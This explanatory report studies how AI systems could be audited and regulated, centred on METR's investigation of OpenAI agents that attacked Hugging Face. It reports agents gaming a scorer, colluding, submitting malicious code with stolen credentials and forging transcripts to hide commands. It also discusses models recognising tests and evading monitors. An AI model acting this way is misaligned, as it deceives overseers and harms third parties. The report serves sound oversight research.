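| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
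| Cybersecurity at nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 |

This method is rough. For nuclear plants, it scales 40 people up to as many as 2,000. It would also double the estimated staff if AI companies doubled their revenue but released no more models than before. Stein and colleagues call the estimate simplistic and acknowledge that an industry's size may not match its need for audits.

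One estimate is that a single threat would need up to a dozen auditors. A government testing models from five companies at the same time for hacking, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control would then need up to 240 people (12 auditors × 4 threats × 5 companies), not counting managers or anyone who inspects the companies' security. The EU AI Office has only 36 model evaluators.

The mix of skills also matters. Technical specialists make up 70–90% of the staff in the public bodies that directly examine aircraft and medical devices. Stein and colleagues recommend a pool of approved outside experts for busy periods, and funding from taxpayers and industry fees. A compulsory fee, like the pooled fund in Anthropic's proposal, would not depend on the result of an inspection. It could also help a public body pay salaries closer to those at the companies it inspects.

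They think another benefit of direct government audits is that officials learn from them. In medicine and aviation, public bodies used what they learned to write clearer guidelines, and private auditors could then take over some of the work. The FAA's experience with Boeing is a reason not to hand over all of it.

Stein and colleagues did not measure how well the nine systems worked. They had to assume, following earlier research on governance, that a system is effective when the type of auditor suits the risks and the costs of checking. If an industry chose the wrong arrangement for political or historical reasons, their method could lead them to recommend the same mistake for AI.

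## AI systems as inspectors: cost, accuracy and independence

A large country might need hundreds of inspectors to examine frontier AI companies, and AI systems could do part of their work. The evaluator METR tried this in the summer of 2026, when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents they used ran on an OpenAI model, and other copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

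### METR's investigation

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the attack on Hugging Face to a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym, which OpenAI gave to tens of thousands of agents in July. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents that could not solve them looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 exchanged messages and files through a shared software store. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

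There was far too much evidence for three people to read. It included more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a model processes), so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol.

These analysis agents searched the full set of transcripts 12 times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records. They rated each example from 1 to 5. Other agents then read and summarised the highest-rated examples and some random ones. Agents also traced messages to their senders and worked out when events had happened. The agents produced well over a thousand pages in total.

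The researchers chose the questions, read many of the messages and parts of the transcripts, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. An analysis agent had usually picked the passages they read, so they were unlikely to notice anything that every agent had passed over. They did not have time to read much of the output from several searches.

The AI analysis was most reliable where METR could check it against a known answer. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so an agent wrote a program to estimate it from clock readings in the text. METR tested the program by hiding a known reading and having the program estimate it from the others. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds.

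The agents did worse on tasks that needed judgement. One missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Some of the attacking agents had developed a trick that made a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. An early search for deception missed this trick, but a later search found it in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the forgeries METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out better forgeries.

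GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to be too charitable. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under the label "isolated diagnostics". The analysis agent that summarised this episode did not make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other attacking agents had approved the plan.

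About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the rest ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model. Wijk and colleagues did not notice any analysis agent lying to them, but were not confident that they would have caught it. They thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. But three people could not have read all the transcripts in six days, so most of the evidence would have gone unread without AI.

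### What OpenAI controlled

METR took no payment from OpenAI except about $400,000 in free credits, and it had relied on free credits before. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that thieves had stolen one of METR's access keys in March and used $600,000 worth of credits that METR was also not paying for.

METR depended on OpenAI for more than the credits. OpenAI first offered two days of access and about 80 transcripts. It later raised the number of transcripts to about 285, but a check suggested that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then invited the researchers back and gave them another batch of about 1,200, some of which they already had. The final set covered a little over 90% of activity on the agents' message board. OpenAI also raised the limit on METR's analysis from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute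 and switched off safety filters that had blocked some of the work.

A less cooperative company could have refused any of these requests, and the investigation would have been much weaker. OpenAI also set the dates and agreed the seven questions that METR could examine. The questions left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published findings and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

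The outside investigators admit they knew that a difficult investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their findings, but an inspector with a legal right of entry would not have had to consider whether they would be invited back. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company also engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its own key findings.

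### A simple model of inspection

AI inspectors are attractive partly because they are cheap. A simple game-theory model shows how much their low cost could help and when it would not.

Suppose a firm gains *g* by breaking a safety rule and pays a penalty *F* if an inspector catches it. An inspection costs *c* and detects a violation with probability *d*. Detecting a violation is worth *b* to the inspector, for example because it prevents harm to the public.

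If the inspector never came, the firm would always cheat. If the firm always cheated, the inspector would always come, and the firm would stop. The model therefore settles where each side is unpredictable and neither can gain by changing its behaviour. For the firm, this means that the gain from cheating equals the average penalty:

**inspection rate = g ÷ (d × F)**

For the inspector, the cost of an inspection has to equal its average benefit:

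**cheating rate = c ÷ (d × b)**

The table uses a gain of $2 million, a penalty of $20 million and a benefit of $50 million per detected violation.

| Type of inspection | Cost | Chance of detection | Inspection rate | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive and accurate | $4 million | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Cheap and accurate | $0.4 million | 80% | 12.5% | 1% |
| Cheap and inaccurate | $0.4 million | 20% | 50% | 4% |

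Cutting the cost of inspection by 90% leaves the inspection rate unchanged, because the firm cares only about its chance of paying the penalty. Cheating falls because a cheap inspection is worth doing even when violations are rare. Cheap inspections that are less accurate still lead to less cheating than expensive ones, although the inspector has to visit four times as often.

This advantage disappears if accuracy falls too far. If inspections detect less than 10% of violations, even a firm that is always inspected expects to pay less in penalties than the $2 million it gains from a violation, so no inspection rate can deter it. Raising the penalty to $100 million would lower this threshold to 2%.

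The model assumes that both sides know all these numbers, care only about money and choose without seeing what the other does. It also assumes that a firm always pays when caught, that inspectors never accuse an honest firm, and that a firm cannot make violations harder to detect. These are strong assumptions for frontier AI. Nobody knows the detection rate for most dangerous behaviour, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to falsify their records.

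The benefit *b* of detecting a violation also depends on who the inspector is. A public body may count the harm it prevents as a benefit, while a private inspection firm may gain only some reputation and risk losing a client. If detecting a violation were worth $1 million to the private inspector, the cheating rate would be 50% even if inspections were cheap and accurate. Better technology therefore does not remove the conflict of interest that made Gujarat's factory auditors unreliable.

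A government could also fix the inspection rate in law. If it inspected slightly more than 12.5% of firms regardless of how many it expected to cheat, no firm in this model would gain by cheating. Without such a law, an inspector who decides each year whether to inspect would be tempted to stop once violations became rare.

### How accurate are AI judges?

AI judges (models that assess the output or behaviour of other AI systems) tend to miss the same things, so running an inaccurate AI inspector many times helps less than it would if the misses were independent. With independent misses, ten inspections that each detect 20% of violations would together catch 89% of them. The ten would cost $4 million, the same as a single inspection that detects 80%.

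Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven companies or model families, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In two tests, MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In a third, AlphaNLI, they chose between two explanations. For these three tests, the correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. In the fourth, RewardBench, the models picked the better of two AI responses. Each test had 1,000 questions.

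| Test | Majority vote of nine judges | Best single judge | Prediction if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Adding eight judges to the best one barely helped on MNLI and made results worse on the other tests. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the prediction, apart from one unstable method that did better on one test and worse on another. An earlier study by Verga and colleagues found that panels of smaller models beat a single large judge. Kohli explains the difference by noting that a panel can easily beat an average judge without beating the best one.

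These tests measure agreement with ordinary annotators on short questions, not with safety experts on a long investigation. METR's experience is closer to such an investigation, and there the analysis agents had clearly worse judgement than human researchers. Many of Kohli's judges, such as GPT-4o, are also much older than the best models of late 2026. Newer models may well score higher, but their remaining errors would not necessarily be independent.

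Inspectors also have to judge systems that may be more capable than their own tools. METR could not use the research model behind most of the attack, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for its analysis. Kohli cites a 2025 theoretical result by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it assesses, correcting the judge's bias can at most halve the amount of independently verified data an evaluation needs.

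An AI inspector's errors affect the cost of inspection as well as its accuracy, because people have to check the AI's work. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) gives a formula for how much they need to check. Suppose an AI inspector gets 55% of its judgements right, and reviewers catch 65% of the errors in the work they see. To make 80% of the final judgements right, they have to review about 85% of the work. If the AI gets 75% right, reviewing 31% is enough. A moderately accurate AI inspector can therefore save much less labour than its low running cost suggests.

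Azevedo also warns that corrections can hide how poor the AI's original work was. An inspectorate that looks only at its finished reports may trust the AI more each year because people keep fixing the AI's mistakes. The inspectorate should therefore record the AI's error rate before anyone corrects the work.

### Counting effective votes

The standard formula for the value of a panel comes from survey statistics:

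**effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine if *r* is 0, because one judge's mistake doesn't change the chance that another will make it too, but they count as only one if *r* is 1, because they all fail on the same questions.

On RewardBench, Kohli found a correlation (*r*) of 0.44 between judges, so nine judges provided about two effective votes (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.44)). On MNLI the correlation was 0.39, and nine judges provided 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1 ÷ *r*, which is about 2.3 votes on RewardBench. On MNLI, five judges already provided 90% of the full panel's effective votes.

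Agreement among AI judges is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges would be. On the MNLI benchmark, nine judges all agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. An inspectorate could therefore make a serious mistake by treating nine matching AI verdicts as near-proof of safety.

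People's errors overlap too, though apparently less. Kohli estimates that ten labels from human annotators were worth four to six effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step did not make them more independent, and on MNLI it raised their average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46, perhaps because they made similar mistakes in their reasoning.

### Do AI judges favour their relatives?

If an AI judge is lenient towards models like itself, adding more copies of it would make the bias worse. The evidence for such favouritism is limited. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites a measurement of GPT-4's preference for its own writing. GPT-4 scored 0.520 on a scale where zero means no preference, which suggests a substantial bias. But GPT-4 is an old model, and a preference for its own writing does not show that a model would excuse misconduct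 by a related model.

METR's observation is more relevant but harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. That agent was usually based on another OpenAI model, so the cause may be favouritism, but any model might do the same after reading a long, persuasive account of why an action was justified. METR could have tested this by giving the same transcripts to another company's model, or by giving GPT-5.6 Sol comparable transcripts from a competitor's agents.

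### What independence means between models

Professional rules on auditor independence deal mainly with people and money. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that an audit of an AI agent needs a grade from 0 to 3 on three separate questions:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What does the auditor's AI share with the audited AI? | Who could alter the evidence undetected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited agent or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting | The agent |
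| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the AI supplier |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | At most a cloud service | The AI supplier, by inventing records before they are locked |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, that appoints and pays it | No learned component, with fixed checks that others can repeat | Only someone who has broken into the secure hardware |

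The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. A regulator's auditor that used the audited company's model and relied on the agent's own account would get a 0. If a supplier does not reveal how its model relates to the audited one, the second grade cannot be higher than 1.

By these definitions, METR's investigation would probably get a 2 for control, since METR was a separate organisation working with OpenAI's resources. It would get a 1 at best for shared components, and a 0 for the attacking agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence came from OpenAI's own logs, which would normally earn a 1. The overall grade would therefore be 0 or 1, even though the researchers were independent and careful. Findings that a person checked directly deserve more trust, because a person doesn't run on the same model as the agent.

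If a company and its inspector use the same AI model, the same input can fool both. For example, a hidden instruction in a document that misleads the company's agent will tend to mislead the inspector's as well. Suppose the company's AI monitor and the inspector's AI each miss 10% of serious faults. If their misses are independent, 1% of serious faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.44, about 5% do, which means the inspector overlooks nearly half of the faults the company missed.

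Using judges from different suppliers makes them only slightly more independent. In Kohli's main test, the average correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. Each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Similar training data and methods could explain this, though Kohli did not test the cause. Questions that are hard for every judge explain only part of the correlation.

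Inspectors with separate origins do not necessarily make independent errors. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than expected by chance. A panel of unrelated models, or of unrelated people, could likewise struggle with the same difficult cases.

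Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculated how different audits might perform on an agent that checks a company's invoices. They considered several faults, including a hidden instruction that suppresses a warning and an operator who rewrites the logs. The table shows the chance that each audit would find and report the fault it handles worst.

| Audit | Chance for the worst-handled fault |
|---|---|
| Outside firm using the same model family as the agent, with tamper-evident records | 8.9% |
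| Internal team using unrelated AI and secure records | 51.6% |
| Regulator's auditor using unrelated AI and ordinary logs | 0% |
| Regulator's auditor using unrelated AI and secure records | 85.9% |

These percentages come from assumed values, not from tests of real audits. For example, the first row assumes that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses share a cause with the agent's own misses. If this share is much lower, the outside firm does better. The zero in the third row depends less on such assumptions, because no auditor can find a deleted event in a log that shows no trace of the deletion.

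The model leaves out false alarms. An AI inspector that flagged every transaction would be useless, even though it would detect every fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors whose performance has been measured to publish their false-alarm rate alongside their detection rate. They also want the final opinion signed by a named person who has the authority to withhold it.

### When the inspected model knows it is a test

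An inspection also depends on how much the inspected system reveals. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews and other sources to assess how auditing and monitoring might become harder.

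UK AISI reported in October and December that newer models more often mentioned being tested and were harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

An AI system that behaves well only when it recognises a test is less likely to be caught, even if the inspector makes no mistake. In the inspection model, this is like detection falling from 80% towards 20%, which eventually makes deterrence impossible. Adding more judges would not help, because they would all read the same misleading record. If a transcript were forged, nine unrelated judges could likewise agree about a command that the computer never ran.

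### What a public inspector could change

Private and public inspectors would buy many of the same models, so both would face correlated errors. Both would also have to deal with models that recognise when they are being tested. Government use does not make an AI judge more accurate. But several of the weaknesses in METR's investigation came from its dependence on OpenAI, and a public body could remove most of those.

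Money is the simplest problem to fix. A public body could pay for its own computing power from taxes or a compulsory industry fee, and $400,000 is a modest sum for a government. Private evaluators have also tried to set their own limits. In 2025, a group of them proposed minimum conditions covering access to models, payment that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*). However, a developer can avoid these conditions by choosing a less demanding evaluator.

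If the inspected company supplied the model, it could control how fast the inspectors worked and which requests its filters blocked, even if a public body paid for the credits. The public body could instead use a competitor's model or run an openly available one on its own computers. The open model might be less capable, so inspectors could use it to check a sample of a stronger model's conclusions. They would learn most from cases where the two models disagreed, though agreement would not prove that both were right.

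Legal powers could also set the terms of access. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), outside researchers can usually study only a model's outputs, while regulators may see some or all of its internal workings. An inspector with a right to such access could have asked for the full set of transcripts on the first day and examined OpenAI's safeguards too.

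METR itself proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and examine the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, and thought the law should require this for incidents above a set severity. Such independence would have prevented OpenAI from deciding which parts of the agents' reasoning the public could read.

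A public body could also require developers to store their agents' records where neither the agents nor the company could change them unnoticed. An inspector would then have less reason to worry about forgery. Secure storage would not help if a record was false when the system made it, so the method of recording also matters.

Public officials could also test each inspector's AI by inserting known violations into a set of transcripts and counting how many it found and how often it raised a false alarm. This would work like the random rechecks in Gujarat and supply the detection rate required for the inspection model. A private verifier could run the same test on itself, but a public body could keep secret which cases were planted and test every verifier on the same set.

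Public powers would help less with models that recognise tests. Officials could demand records from ordinary use, where models are less likely to behave as if they were being tested, but those records become less informative as less of the models' reasoning is visible. Inspectors will therefore need some checks that do not rely on a model's behaviour or on another model's assessment. Comparing PIP's silicone purchases with its finished implants, which TÜV Rheinland never did, would have been such a check. At an AI company, an inspector could compare the computing power used with the training runs declared.

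## AI systems in setting thresholds and showing compliance

An AI inspector checks products against a threshold that people have set. AI systems could also propose the threshold, negotiate it on behalf of the people it affects, or show that a firm meets it. Suppose a government wants to limit how much a model may help someone make a pathogen. Proposing the limit requires evidence about models and a view on how much danger is acceptable. Negotiating it means finding terms that the developer, its customers and the public would all accept. Showing compliance is closer to measurement, because the limit is already fixed.

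### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures often delegate decisions to agencies with more expertise. Congress, for example, lets the FAA write safety rules for airliners. Few members of Congress could evaluate a flight-control system, which makes it hard for them to judge the agency's work. An expert agency may also stray from its purpose, for example by growing too close to the industry it regulates. Caputo (2025) argues in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that people who use AI systems to govern AI face the same two problems, and that American administrative law offers some ways to manage them.

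Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a question of great importance. The agency has to consider the evidence and put its reasons on the record, so that a court can review its decision without redoing the technical work. Before making a rule, it normally has to publish a draft and answer comments from the public, who may know things the agency does not. Caputo wants similar conditions for AI systems that help write rules.

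His main example is the threshold at which an AI company must run a full set of safety tests on a model. An AI system could study models' capabilities and the outside risks, then draft a threshold for an accountable person to accept or reject. The draft is much easier to check if it follows from a clear principle. Suppose officials want full tests for any model with more than a 2% chance of having a dangerous ability. The AI finds that the ability turned up in 1% of past models that scored below 40 on a screening test, and in 4% of those that scored between 40 and 50, so it proposes full tests for models that score 40 or more. A person can check the data and the arithmetic. The officials chose the 2% limit, but if they had asked only for a "safe" threshold, the AI would also have had to decide how much risk was acceptable.

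Caputo suggests that people may need to design "critical risk thresholds" themselves, or at least instruct and supervise the AI closely. This fits his example if a threshold for further testing matters less than one that blocks a release. But the difference can be small, because a dangerous model that is never fully tested may be released.

The accountable person's approval can also become a formality. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that people who approve an AI system's suggestions may stop judging them independently. An official who has accepted 50 good proposals in a row is unlikely to read the next one closely. The agency could occasionally insert a proposal with a known flaw to see whether the official catches it.

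### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Courts expect an agency to give its true reasons for a decision, not a justification it invented afterwards. Caputo would ask AI systems for reasons too. He thinks studying a model's internal workings and monitoring the reasoning it writes down could eventually give people more insight into its reasons than they have into an official's motives.

Reed and colleagues are more doubtful. Citing a 2025 paper by Barez and colleagues, they note that a model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible account that has "no necessary connection with the truth". The account's plausibility is therefore poor evidence that it is true, though this does not mean that such accounts are usually false. The decline in visible reasoning that UK AISI reported may make this problem worse.

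Officials can test a stated reason by changing the evidence and running the model again. If an AI system's stated reason for proposing a score of 40 is two accidents in biology laboratories, officials can remove the accidents from its files and repeat the request a hundred times. If it still proposes 40 each time, the accidents were probably not decisive. No court can rerun an agency's decision with one fact missing, so an AI system's reasons are easier to test in this way. But the method only tests influences that someone thinks to vary. A model might favour its own developer's products without this ever appearing in its stated reasons, and officials would discover it only if they swapped the companies' names.

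A false explanation also matters less when people can check the proposal in another way. If an engineer calculates a boiler's bursting pressure correctly, the figure is sound whatever the engineer's motive. The stated reasons matter more when a proposal depends on a judgement, such as how bad a rare disaster would be. This supports keeping people in charge of the most serious thresholds.

### Bargaining in place of regulation

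Regulators set limits on pollution and noise partly because the people affected cannot easily negotiate limits themselves. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier argues that AI agents could make such negotiation easier. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict privately if bargaining did not take too much time and money.

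Suppose a factory would gain $2 million a year by raising its emissions, and each of 10,000 residents would suffer $150 of harm, or $1.5 million in total. If the factory paid each resident $175, everyone would be better off and the factory would keep $250,000. But if each negotiation costs $100 in time and legal fees, bargaining costs $1 million and the deal fails. If AI agents can negotiate for $1 per resident, bargaining costs $10,000 and the deal goes ahead. If the harm is instead $250 per resident, or $2.5 million in total, the factory's gain is too small to compensate everyone and emissions stay where they are. In either case, nobody has to guess a single correct limit for the whole country.

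Krier's examples include a delivery lorry that pays more to enter a street where a child has asthma, and a developer who must buy homeowners' consent before putting up an ugly building. Because one homeowner could hold out for an absurd sum, Krier proposes that homeowners privately state the least they would accept, and that software combine the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer at a common price. He expects this to make honesty the best strategy. That is plausible for most homeowners, but if everyone has to agree, the one with the highest figure sets the price and can still gain by exaggerating. Krier would also charge people who repeatedly name excessive prices.

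Even with free bargaining, someone has to decide who starts with which rights. That decision determines whether a factory must pay residents for polluting their air or residents must pay the factory to stop. A poor farmer may sell a right cheaply because he needs the money now. Krier calls the starting position a collective choice and leaves it to democratic politics, which he thinks AI agents could improve by representing citizens in more detailed debates.

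He also keeps the state as a "framework guarantor" that defines property rights, runs the courts and enforces contracts and criminal law. If a lorry company's agent agrees to a fee and the company refuses to pay, a court has to make the company pay. The state would make fewer detailed rules than it does today, but the bargains would depend on it for enforcement.

One reader of the essay objected that the effort of bargaining is sometimes useful because it shows how much people care. The same is true of public comments on draft rules. An agency learns much more about how much people care from 100,000 letters that each took an evening to write than from 100,000 that AI agents wrote in a minute.

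### Bargaining over a catastrophe

Suppose releasing a model adds a one in a million chance of a pandemic that kills 80 million people, about 1% of the world's population. Each person's added risk of death is one in 100 million. If people value their lives at $10 million each when they accept small risks, everyone should accept 10 cents for this one, and the developer could settle with all 8 billion people for $800 million. The deal fails for several reasons, even though it looks affordable for a large company.

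Everyone on Earth is a party to the exchange. One refusal would block the release, and letting a majority overrule the rest would make the exchange involuntary. People not yet born have no agents, and an agent appointed for them would have no client to consult. The price also depends on the probability of disaster, which nobody knows. If it is 1 in 10,000, the fair payment is $80 billion. The developer knows most about the model and gains from a lower estimate. If the disaster happens, the dead cannot receive compensation, and the company could not afford to pay it.

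Krier accepts most of this. He writes that a person who intends to release a pathogen is not someone to bargain with, and that some technologies could create dangers that cannot be meaningfully priced. The state has to prohibit these. His argument therefore supports replacing some rules about noise, traffic and local pollution, but not the thresholds that frontier AI companies and governments set for biological weapons or loss of control.

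Agents could still help people take part in setting those thresholds. The committee that wrote the boiler code had no member representing people who worked near boilers, and small groups today struggle to follow years of technical meetings. An agent could read every draft and tell a patients' group which clauses affect its members. The group would still need a seat or a vote, because a company has little reason to bargain with people who cannot withhold anything from it.

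### Cheaper compliance

Once a threshold exists, a firm has to show that it complies, and much of that work is reading, testing and writing. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) calls the use of AI for these tasks automated compliance. An AI developer's own systems could attack a model to find its weaknesses, run standard safety tests, write the required reports and answer regulators' questions. O'Keefe generally favours more regulation of AI than Frazier does, but both think cheaper compliance would make their disagreement easier to settle.

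The potential savings are large. California estimated that initial compliance with its 2018 consumer privacy law would cost about $55 billion. One study that O'Keefe and Frazier cite found that the average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on tasks related to regulation.

Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, expects AI to bring compliance costs close to zero. He points out that the EU's AI Act mostly requires companies to document their systems, analyse datasets and write instructions, which language models do well. But he leaves out the cost of changing a product and the sales a company loses if it has to withdraw one.

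Some duties are also hard to automate. A rule may require a company's board to examine a risk, or a developer to wait six months before sharing a model's files. AI cannot shorten the six months, and a board that leaves its review to an AI system has not complied. Ohm adds that legislators might write needlessly complicated laws if they know machines will deal with them, and the people subject to those laws could then no longer understand them.

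Reports that take little effort to produce are also weaker evidence. An automated check is only as good as the information it receives. Marino and Lane (2026) say in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that this information must be complete, up to date and verifiable. Verifiability is the hardest requirement to meet, because a developer may use data from suppliers it does not trust and cannot always inspect. For example, an AI system could have written an excellent report for PIP on its approved silicone without discovering that the factory was using another kind.

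Marino and Lane describe a system in which an "Inspector" program looks for violations and a "Mechanic" program repairs them, repeating the cycle until the Inspector finds none. This could fix real faults within minutes, but the Mechanic could also learn to pass the Inspector's checks without fixing the fault, much as OpenAI's agents tried to fool their scorer. A regulator should therefore use a separate test for the final check.

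### A duty that waits for a tool

O'Keefe and Frazier propose "automatability triggers", under which some AI laws would take effect only when AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. Their sample law would fine anyone who exports certain models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without authorisation. It covers models that cost more than $10 million to train and that substantially help people without advanced training to engineer a pathogen. The help is substantial if it raises their chance of success by 50% or halves their costs, compared with having only the internet.

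Testing for this now takes human experts, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. The duty would therefore begin one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated tool met four conditions:

- it can tell whether the law covers a model;
- it wrongly flags at most 1% of the models that are not covered, and misses at most 1% of those that are;
- every affected firm can use it on fair terms for at most $10,000 per model;
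- it produces a clear summary that a person can review.

An error rate of 1% is hard to interpret without knowing how many models the law covers. Suppose, for illustration, that firms test 1,000 models and the law covers 10 of them. The tool will correctly flag about 10, but it will also wrongly flag 1% of the other 990, which is about 10 more. The law therefore covers only about half of the flagged models. The table shows how this share changes with the number of covered models.

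| Covered models among 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 9 | 92% |

The tool would still be useful in the middle case, because experts could examine 20 flagged models far more easily than 1,000. But treating each flag as a final verdict would mean restricting 10 harmless models.

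With 10 covered models, the tool also has about a 10% chance of missing at least one. Missing one model that helps people make pathogens could do much more harm than 10 false alarms. A legislature might therefore prefer a tool that wrongly flags 3% of harmless models but misses only 0.1% of dangerous ones. That tool would produce about 30 false alarms and have a 1% chance of missing a covered model.

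A law that set different limits for the two kinds of error would need to define each one carefully. O'Keefe and Frazier use "false positive" for a harmless model that the tool flags, but Marino and Lane use it for a system that breaks the rules and passes. A legislature that confused the two definitions could set the stricter limit on the wrong error.

### How the duty could start too late

In *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) warn that a dangerous capability may arrive before the tool that makes compliance cheap. Developers would then have no duty during the period when the law mattered most. They add that their sample text does not require the Commerce Secretary to make a decision. An administration that disliked the law could leave it dormant.

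They reply that an AI system able to automate compliance is probably quite advanced, so models from before that point should be less dangerous. This argument is most convincing for dangers that grow with general ability. It is weaker for biology, because a model may give good laboratory advice before any tool can predict how much a beginner gains from it. Anthropic already filtered some of Fable 5's biology requests in June 2026, without waiting for a cheap automated test that could make this prediction.

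Proving that a tool is accurate enough may cause a further delay. A tool that misses 10% of covered models still has a 35% chance of catching every one in a trial of 10. To show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1%, testers would need about 300 covered models and no misses. That many dangerous models should not exist when the law takes effect. Testers could create modified copies of a few models, but the copies would resemble one another, so testing on 300 of them would reveal less than testing on 300 separate models.

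A legislature could reduce these risks by setting a date on which the duty starts even if no tool has qualified. It could also apply the duty immediately to the largest developers, which can pay for human experts, and delay it for smaller firms until a tool qualifies.

O'Keefe and Frazier would also treat firms more lightly if they use an approved tool properly, for example with fewer inspections or a rebuttable presumption that they complied. Firms that gave the tool misleading information would lose this protection. The incentive could spread good tools quickly. But if every developer used the same tool, they could all miss the same problems, and fewer inspections would leave fewer chances to notice them.

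### Regulators' own agents

Financial regulators have been among the more open about their plans for AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, was building its own AI agents by July 2026. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) presents this as a response to a staff shortage among bank regulators. According to Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation*, the FCA's 2026/27 work programme includes generative AI to review documents and a tool to speed up the authorisation of firms, while people keep making the decisions.

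The FCA's board had also asked Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could change retail finance. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) recommends an "agentic supervisory model", in which AI agents would sort firms' submissions, test the evidence against the FCA's expectations and draft requests for more information. It describes a scale that runs from people operating AI tools to people only observing them, and advises the FCA to stop before the last stage. An agent could prepare an action for a supervisor to approve, but could not make enforcement decisions itself.

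The best argument in Mills's review concerns harm that no single firm can see. Suppose 100 lenders use the same AI model, and an update makes each of them wrongly reject two more customers a week. Each lender may dismiss this as chance, while a regulator with data from all of them would see 200 extra rejections a week. To find such patterns, the FCA would need firms to supply timely data in a standard form. He expects large firms to manage this sooner than small ones, which may need simpler systems and more time.

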